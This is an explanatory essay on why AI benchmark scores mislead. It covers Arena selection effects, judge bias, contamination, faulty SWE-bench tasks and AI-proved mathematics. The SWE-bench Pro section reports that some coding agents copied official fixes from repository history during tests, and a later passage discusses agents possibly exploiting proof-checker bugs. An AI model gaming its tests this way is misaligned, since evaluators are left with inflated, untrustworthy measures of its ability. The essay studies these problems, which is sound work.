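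Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study this problem in the automatic search for better prompts, where a program may try many instructions for the same model. They call the excess in the winner's score the "winner's curse". The simplest remedy is to retest the winner on questions not used in the search. Their own method, SIREN, makes fuller use of a limited supply of fresh questions. It fixes a shortlist of candidates, then randomly splits the fresh questions in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. It repeats the weighting and scoring with new splits and averages the results, with a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in the selection. In tests with eleven language models, the correction sometimes changed whether the tuned prompt was judged better than the default.

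In SIREN's main experiments, the corrected number is close to a simple average over the shortlist, rather than the score of the single version that a company would release. SIREN weights each candidate in proportion to e^s, where s is its score between 0 and 1, so a candidate that scores 60% gets a weight of 52.5% against 47.5% for one that scores 50%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this weighted average can differ from the performance of the version that the search returns.

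### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Selection can also affect public leaderboards, where a company can gain a good deal of publicity from a small lead. Chatbot Arena, a website started in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their games. If one model's score is D points above another's, it should win a share of

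1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their contests. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

Companies could also enter unreleased models under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 such models from Meta in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. The paper's conference version describes a company that tested 27 versions privately and then released one model, which appeared in second place. A company that tests many versions and releases the highest-scoring one gains an advantage from luck, as described above, over a rival that enters only one model.

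Singh and colleagues disagreed with Arena, which operates the site, mainly over the size of this advantage. Their paper gives two simulation results that are hard to reconcile: a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and one of about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. It calculated that a company testing 50 versions gains about 11 points once the model has 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in.

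In a real experiment, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap, and chance could easily produce a 17-point difference. But a company that can keep the higher-scoring of two identical copies still gains several places without improving its model.

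The same experiment allows a rough check on the two estimates. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. If 27 equally good versions each had a similar number of votes, the best score would on average be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. A lead of that size corresponds to winning 53% of contests. So luck alone probably gave companies far less than 100 points, but enough to affect the rankings where several models are within 20 points of each other.

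Arena, also called LMArena, first defended itself by saying that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Its *Leaderboard Policy* allows only publicly available models in the ranking. The software developer Simon Willison found this defence disappointing because it did not address the paper's main point. If a company picks a version for its high score, releasing that version does not remove the luck from the votes behind the score. Arena later promised to mark a model's score as provisional if its maker had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The score would stay provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, which should remove most of the luck.

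New votes don't correct for a company choosing or training its model to suit the site's visitors. Singh and colleagues entered two release candidates of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Arena considers it good that companies can find their best version this way, but whether it is depends on how well the visitors' votes reflect what other users need. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of the site's data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed requests judged by a language model, so the experiment does not show how much the real ranking would change. Large companies have more of this data to train on. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable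 weights had together received less than a third.

(Both parties have an interest here. Many of the study's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and the operators are defending their own site.)

### When a language model does the marking

Human votes are slow to collect, so many researchers ask a language model to grade the answers. This adds another source of error, because a judge may favour one system's style over another's. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured it with 350,000 judgments, in which nine language models graded answers from dozens of systems on a scale of 0 to 5, three times each. In simplified form, the error variance of a system's average grade is

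A/q + B/j + C/(qj),

where q is the number of questions and j the number of judges. A is how much the system's quality varies from question to question, B is how much individual judges favour or dislike particular systems, and C is everything else. With more questions the terms with A and C shrink, but B/j stays the same. A researcher with a single judge therefore can't get the error below a certain level, however many questions they use.

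Anand calculated the smallest difference between two systems that each test can reliably detect with one judge. It ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28. On MT-Bench, a popular test of 80 questions, the smallest detectable difference was 0.54 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.28 for the difference between two systems. So a typical published gain is about as large as the standard error on MT-Bench. Seventeen of the 60 improvements were measured on MT-Bench, and all 17 were too small for it to detect reliably.

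These numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat. Most of the 60 papers used tests that Anand had not measured. Anand also used the same general grading instructions for every answer, but MT-Bench separated the systems better with its own instructions and reference answers. The nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With six current models as judges, a single judge met the usual standard of reliability on three of the four question sets, but not on MT-Bench.

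Judges agree much more closely when they choose the better of two answers than when they grade each one, but they tend to prefer whichever answer comes first. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median gain in 53 papers that reported win rates was 7.0 points, so a researcher who always shows the new system's answer first could report a typical gain even if the system were no better. Showing each pair in both orders removes the bias, but only about 16% of the papers Anand examined controlled the order. Even with balanced orders and a single judge, 70% of the 53 gains were too small to detect.

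Hardt notes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that language models favour their own answers when used as judges. Researchers can correct for this bias by having people check some of the verdicts. But once the new models being judged are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction saves no more than half the human work.

### First on average

A model can also have the highest average score while doing worse than a rival on most tasks. If a new model is one point worse than its rival on nine of ten tasks and twenty points better on the tenth, its average is 1.1 points higher. It then takes first place, and its makers can call it the state of the art, which a reader would probably take to mean that it is better at most of the tasks.

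Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, proposes three simple checks on such claims:

- Effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads on individual tasks, and should be above 0.2.
- The winner should have the better score on more than 60% of the tasks.
- It should take the removal of more than 20% of the tasks to reverse the order.

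The model in the example fails all three. Its effect size is about 0.17 (1.1/6.6), it wins one task in ten, and its lead disappears when that task is removed.

Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards for language, speech, images, video, tables of data and forecasts, comparing every pair of top models (20 models on most boards). In more than half of the roughly 1,700 comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one check. The share was 39% on a version of MMLU, the set of college-level questions, and 44% on LiveBench, another language-model test. It was highest for forecasting programs. With the same programs and data, it was 62% when the ranking used the average error and 75% when it used the average squared error, which a few large misses can dominate.

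Some failures are expected, because two models of nearly equal ability should fail the check on effect size, and a comparison of the top 20 models includes many such pairs. A model may also be a specialist that deserves its high average. Oh's thresholds are conventions, and a test that a model can fail in any of three ways will produce many failures. However, when Oh relaxed any one threshold on the MMLU leaderboard, the failure rate stayed above 30%. It was higher among the top ten models, whose makers claim the state of the art, than further down. The rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57, so adding tasks did not help much.

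Oh does not ask for new experiments. Authors would tell readers most of what they need to know by writing "ranks first on this benchmark" and giving the share of tasks won.

### Why rankings often hold up

The main reply to these criticisms is that benchmarks can still show which model is better, even if the scores are wrong. The best evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test. They collected photographs from the same website and period as the originals, and hired workers through the same service, with the same instructions, to check the labels. Then they ran old and new models on 10,000 of the new pictures.

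Recht and colleagues split the fall of 11 to 14 points into three possible causes:

fall in score = fitting to the old test pictures + harder new pictures + chance.

With 10,000 pictures, chance could explain only about one point of the drop in accuracy. Overfitting to the old test was also an unlikely cause, because the newer models lost slightly less than the older ones. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each point gained on the old test generally corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were harder. When they used only the easiest pictures they had collected, the models scored almost the same as on the old test.

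Much of that extra difficulty came from how the new pictures were selected. Recht and colleagues had tried to match them to the old ones by how many workers agreed with the label, but each picture had only a few workers, so some pictures with doubtful labels passed by chance. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the agreement again and corrected for this. Their correction left only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point fall unexplained, which means the original study had overstated the problem with ImageNet scores.

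Hardt concludes from results like these that scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models often does. The order is what matters to a researcher choosing between two designs. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, generally also did well on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot from untidy web pictures, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs came out in the same order.

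It makes sense that rankings are more stable than scores. If new questions are harder for every model by about the same amount, all the scores fall but the differences between them remain. The same is true of a strict scoring program or a badly worded instruction that affects all models alike. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* argues that critics and defenders of benchmarks can both be right, because they want the scores for different purposes.

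### When rankings fail

This defence has limits even for ImageNet. On the new pictures, the model that had been first came third, and the one that had been fourth came first. Only 0.4 points had separated these two models on the old test, and most claims to the state of the art concern differences of that size. The old ranking broadly held across the whole field, where scores on the new pictures ranged from 24% to 72%, but it did not show which of the leading models was best.

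A ranking also requires all the models to take the same test under the same conditions. Companies' announcements often mix results from different sources. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that four companies published within a week of each other in September 2026. On AutomationBench, a test for AI agents, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its model Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Opus 5 is ahead in both tables, even though Meta's scores are about twice as high. But combining Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for Sol would put Sol far ahead. An agent's score depends on the software around the model, which determines, for example, what tools the agent has, how long it may work and what happens when a step fails. Companies have an incentive to choose these settings carefully for their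 own new model, and they often take a rival's score from another source.

Equal conditions during the test are not enough if the models have prepared differently for it. The ImageNet models had all learned from the same training pictures, whereas each language model learns from its own collection of text. Hardt compares this to judging two students when one has crammed for the exam. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment with GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems on which language models rank quite differently. After each model had received the same kind of preparation for each test, the two rankings agreed much better. That suggests that part of the original disagreement came from familiarity with the tests. (If models have seen the actual questions, the problem is worse, and it has its own remedies.)

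Many of today's rankings also combine several tests, so the order depends on which tests the organisers include. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was fourth on a much-watched index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis then replaced the index with a new version, and within days Kimi was ninth. About 60% of the new index relies on questions or answers that are not public, so one explanation is that Moonshot had prepared its model for the old, public ones. The physicist Stephen Hsu offered another, that American models are stronger in mathematics and science, which Chinese companies had not made a priority. The change of rank is consistent with both explanations. If Hsu is right, both rankings may be accurate, each for a different mixture of tasks.

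According to Quanta Magazine's October 2026 summary, Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. A ranking of language models deserves most trust when one group has tested all the models under the same conditions, the leads are much larger than the margin of error, and other tests of the same ability give a similar order.

Even a perfectly stable ranking can't show how fast AI is improving. In Recht and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, an early neural network ranked 30th and the best later model ranked first on both the original pictures and the new ones. The early network scored 88.5% on the original pictures and the later model 98.4%, a gain of 9.9 points. On the new pictures they scored 77.5% and 95.5%, a gain of 18 points. The original test therefore understated the progress by almost half in points, but overstated it in terms of error rate, which fell by a factor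 of seven on the original pictures and a factor of five on the new ones.

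## Leaked answers and faulty test questions

A score means little if the model has already seen the answers. A longer test under equal conditions doesn't fix this, because it only measures the wrong thing more precisely. Marking errors also distort scores, though they can lower them as easily as raise them.

### Answers in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the data a model learned from. It usually happens without any intent to cheat. In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, and copies have since spread across the web. A company can search its training data for the questions and delete them, but it may miss translations and paraphrases. Outsiders can't search the data, so they look for signs of contamination in the model's behavior.

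One way to check for leaked answers is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score falls. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. They matched the two sets on the number of steps in a solution, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems correctly. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and in several model families the drop appeared at almost every size. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. They may well have seen GSM8K too, but they could also solve problems they had not seen.

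Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact wording of GSM8K problems tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memory of the wording therefore partly explains which models lost most, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and used a program to generate 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, but the difference was negligible for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. The study became famous for another experiment, in which the researchers added an irrelevant remark to each question. In a problem about counting kiwis, for example, they mentioned that five of the fruit were smaller than average, and some models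 subtracted five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. This drop shows a real weakness, but it is little evidence of contamination. Rewording detects leaks only if the new question is as hard as the old one, and a misleading remark makes a question harder even for a model that has never seen the original.

Researchers can also use questions that did not exist when the model was trained. School contests such as the AIME supply a new set every year. In *MathArena* (2025), Mislav Balunović and colleagues tested models on contests soon after they took place and found strong signs of contamination in the scores for AIME 2024. The best models still did well on hard 2025 contests that they could not have seen. New questions soon lose this advantage, though, because they too end up on the web.

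The most direct test for leaked questions is to give a model part of a problem and see whether it can recite the rest. Mingqi Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each of 500 competition problems. It completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. It completed none of the problems published after its release. Qwen had seemed to improve on these same 500 problems after training with random rewards, so the training may partly have brought out answers the model had already memorized. When Wu and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems instead, correct rewards reliably improved its performance but random rewards did not.

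Reciting a test question proves that a model has seen it, but doesn't show how much this raised the model's score, because the model might have solved the question anyway. A model that fails to recite a question may still have learned something useful from the leaked text.

### Practice for one kind of test

Familiarity with a type of test can reorder a ranking of language models, and it can also make new models look better than old ones. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt measured this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) by comparing more than fifty models with downloadable weights. After adjusting for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model, they found that models released after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and about 17 points higher on GSM8K than older models.

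They then gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions or school mathematics, depending on the test. After this, the older models did almost as well as the newer ones. So the newer models' apparent advantage at a given amount of compute came from practice at these kinds of questions.

Nobody had necessarily done anything wrong, since a company whose customers want help with mathematics has a good reason to train on it. But a forecaster who took those 17 points as a sign of better training methods in general would have expected similar gains on tasks the models hadn't been trained on. The study covers models several generations old and doesn't imply that later gains have the same cause.

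### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of a benchmark becoming unreliable is SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark from 2023. It consists of problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the fix that the project later adopted. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and the other checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if all the tests pass.

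The projects' own programmers had written the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests sometimes failed other fixes that were just as good. This mattered to OpenAI because, under its rules for dangerous capabilities (the Preparedness Framework), it tracks how well its models can act on their own. A test that understates ability could make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500. It released them on August 13, 2024, in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, about twice its score on the original one.

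Companies began routinely citing SWE-bench Verified scores in their announcements. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only six points, to 80.9%. Either the models had nearly stopped improving at this kind of work or something was wrong with the tasks they hadn't solved. OpenAI investigated and published its findings on February 23 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

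The audit covered 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests depended on details that the description didn't require. One task is to change Pylint, a program that checks Python code, and its tests require a function called "get_annotation". That name isn't in the description, so a programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered work outside the description. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy repaired three faults, but the task described only one of them and the tests checked all three. The other seven tasks had assorted faults.

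OpenAI had picked the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which is close enough to 80.9% to explain why progress had slowed.

OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, which o3 had solved consistently. If some tests were lenient enough to accept a wrong fix, most of them would be for those tasks. The audit was therefore much better at finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them.

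Some models had also solved tasks that should have been almost impossible. OpenAI counted 31 solved by its own GPT-5.2. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had appeared in Django around version 4.1, and added it.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task to find out whether other companies' models had also memorized fixes. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to draw details from each model. Another language model judged how much the answers revealed, and the worst cases were checked again for hints that GPT-5 might have given. Given part of one sentence, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition central to a Django fix. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method involved in a fix to the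 astronomy library Astropy and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the corrected line of code.

These examples show that all three models had seen some of the material. But OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, so the examples don't measure the effect on scores. Some of this knowledge is also legitimate, because Django is a popular public program and an experienced human programmer may remember how a later version works too.

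A rough calculation suggests that, at least on the faulty tasks, bad marking lowered the models' scores more than memory raised them. If a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks (80%), including 31 of the 82 faulty ones, it has solved 369 of the other 418, or 88%. How much memory helped with those 369 is unknown, because the scoring program gives the same mark to a remembered fix and a new one.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and urged other companies to do the same. It had something to gain, since an Anthropic model had the score of 80.9%, but the evidence reflected at least as badly on OpenAI's own model. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement is reasonable for small differences near the top, but not for the whole rise since 2024, because GPT-4o was also trained on a great deal of public code and still failed two thirds of the tasks.

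### The replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks drawn from public and private projects. When OpenAI questioned models about these tasks in the same way, it found fewer and weaker signs of memorization, and no model could recite a complete fix. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, less than five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code, and a researcher then judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their review put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate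 of about 30%.

An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's total also includes tasks whose tests were too lenient, so the two audits agree more closely than they appear to. The agents found that lenient tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers found 9.4%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's figures are 23.3% and 24.7%.

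The top score seems too high given these numbers. A score of 80.3% means 587 tasks solved, but the agents' review left only 531 sound tasks. At least 56 of the passes were therefore on broken tasks, and lenient tests can explain only about 30 of them. By the engineers' count, at least 105 passes were on broken tasks, and lenient tests can explain about 69. The best model therefore passed at least roughly 26 to 36 tasks in which the tests or instructions should have made it fail. It may have guessed what the tests required, since programmers often choose the same obvious name for a function, or it may have already known the answer.

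An agent can even find the answer during the test. Software projects keep a record of every change, and if the organisers restore the old code but leave later entries in the record, the agent can look up the official fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions in this way. A twin test would not catch this if its tasks came with the same kind of record. Researchers have to read the log of the agent's actions to detect the copying, and can prevent it by deleting the later entries and blocking web access.

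OpenAI did not name another replacement. It called for experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing, rather than adapting programmers' old discussions. That costs far more than collecting tasks automatically, but AI agents can now do much of the checking, as they did in this audit.

### Problems that nobody had solved

All these doubts concern questions with known answers. If AI progress came mostly from leaked answers, models should do badly on questions that nobody has answered yet.

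FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, comes close to meeting that condition. Mathematicians wrote the problems for it and left most of them unpublished. When Epoch introduced Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

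Answers could have leaked even here, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to many of the problems and solutions. But Epoch withheld some solutions, and a model could not have reached 97.6% without solving nearly all of those problems too. The revision of the tier could hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024.

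Open problems are a stricter test, provided no one has already solved them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding solutions in older papers.

Leaked answers and faulty test questions cannot explain the results of autumn 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood ones. In October, AI proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which only requires the real parts to stay below some fixed number less than 1. Human experts have since worked through that proof, and Quanta Magazine's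 *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes one mathematician calling the implications "staggering". Levent Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis followed in November.

Nobody could have marked its 17 million lines by hand. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), explain how they satisfied themselves on four points:

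1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not an altered one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
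4. The proof doesn't exploit a fault in the checking program. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it.

AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people wondered whether an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, much as a coding agent might cheat on its test. Breitner (2026) regards this as a theoretical concern in *Riemann con leche*, having never seen an agent try it unless asked to. Breitner had nevertheless just built one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and that checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

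A check in Lean covers only what is written in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof published with it, so the successful check did not show whether the written proof was right. Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it has no written version. A written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages.

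The AI's share of the credit is less clear. According to Torres, Alpöge worked with Claude for months, repeatedly guiding it with expert knowledge. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a specialist can do with a current model than of what the model can do alone. The 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October are better evidence of the latter, since most came from a single prompt.

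Computer science offers another case with little human guidance. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight, such as length, that connects every point in a network. Any method must look at each link at least once, so the best possible running time is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of links. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan achieved this with a method that relies on random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close without randomness. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, finally reached linear time without randomness on November 23, 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely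 GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer.

A model can't have memorised an answer that did not yet exist, though it can have learned the methods from the many papers on the subject, as mathematicians do. These results therefore rule out leaked answers as the main cause of the gains on mathematics tests. They don't show that any particular score is sound, and they aren't evidence about SWE-bench, where leaks have been documented.

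Solved open problems are also a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. People seldom hear about the problems a model failed to solve, and a total such as 377 gives no success rate without the number attempted. Open problems also vary enormously in difficulty, and some are open only because few people have tried them. Epoch AI has tried to address this with a benchmark of problems, fixed in advance, that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the problems are sorted by importance, based on mathematicians' opinions. But nobody can know beforehand how hard an unsolved problem is, so a score on such a list will always be rough.

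### The Fields medallists' letter

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result. They wrote that AI companies' push to solve problems "as a benchmark" harms both mathematics and its community. Within a week the letter had more than 7,000 signatures.

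The signatories state that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". This is strong evidence that the ability is real, because the signatories are alarmed by the technology and had good reason to play it down. One of them, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao has since come to think the situation has become much worse.

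They object that a solved problem is no longer reliable evidence of new understanding. Mathematicians have valued famous problems because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas that others could study, simplify and eventually teach. A company that aims its models directly at a solution may get it without that understanding, and often announces it before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. The letter also warns that mass-producing such results could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas, partly because students learn by working on problems.

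Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but declined to sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, argues that mathematicians have always differed over whether solving problems is a means to understanding or the other way round, and that neither attitude is the right one. OpenAI has given him early access to its models but has not paid him. He also had a reason to wish the models less success, because he led a group in Cambridge that was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models learned to prove theorems without any of the group's insights.

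Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen points out that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, and that a community can interpret an AI's proof together. The experts who worked through the quasi-Riemann proof have shown that this is possible. That work has hardly begun for the Riemann hypothesis itself, so mathematicians know that it is true but do not yet understand why.

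## Whether test scores predict useful work

A test can be fair, correctly marked and free of leaked answers, and still measure the wrong thing. A learner who passes the written part of a driving test knows the rules of the road but may be unable to park. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can measure directly.

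### What a score on GSM8K stands for

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks the GSM8K test down into an ability, a task and a scoring rule. The ability is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", and the task is to answer short word problems in school arithmetic. The scoring rule is exact match, meaning that a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one.

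A company that cites a high score as proof of mathematical reasoning assumes that the problems test that skill and that the scoring measures it. But the problems need only a few steps of elementary arithmetic, so they leave out most of what mathematicians would call reasoning. Exact-match scoring gives full marks for a right number reached by a wrong argument, and no marks for a right answer in a format the program can't read. The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score there doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

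One can check construct validity by comparing tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions. Tests of the same ability should agree, so a model that does well on the AIME should also do well on FrontierMath. Tests of different abilities should agree less. The usual mathematical model treats each score as

score = loading × ability + error,

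where the loading is a number that expresses how strongly the test depends on the ability. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two mathematics tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore have a correlation of 0.72.

The second condition is the harder one to meet with language models. Larger models with more training usually do better at almost everything, so their scores in mathematics and history rise together. A high correlation between two mathematics tests may therefore reflect the models' general quality and be weak evidence about mathematics in particular.

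### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often the makers of benchmarks think about such things. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for language-model benchmarks and found 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, which 29 specialists read. The specialists kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, covering what ability the benchmark was meant to test, where its questions came from, how it was scored and what evidence the paper gave that it was valid.

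About 22% of the papers did not define the ability they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 48% of the definitions in the other papers to be contested, such as those of "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. Only about four benchmarks in ten therefore had a definition that most specialists would accept.

The tasks were often far from real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query for a request in plain language. About 29% used only artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Another weakness was that 12% of the benchmarks used only questions chosen because they were easy to get, and another 27% did so in part, though the paper elsewhere gives 27% as the total. Just over half of the benchmark papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid,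 and 16% used statistical tests or margins of error to compare results.

These judgments are uncertain. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also counts bad practices without measuring their effects. A benchmark may predict useful work quite well without defining what it measures, and a good definition doesn't guarantee that it will. Companies choose only a few benchmarks for their announcements, and those may not resemble the average of the 445 in the review. The review does show that readers can't assume somebody has checked a benchmark's validity.

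### Whether any test can measure general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that, even with better definitions, no set of test questions can stand for a general ability such as understanding language or recognising objects. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

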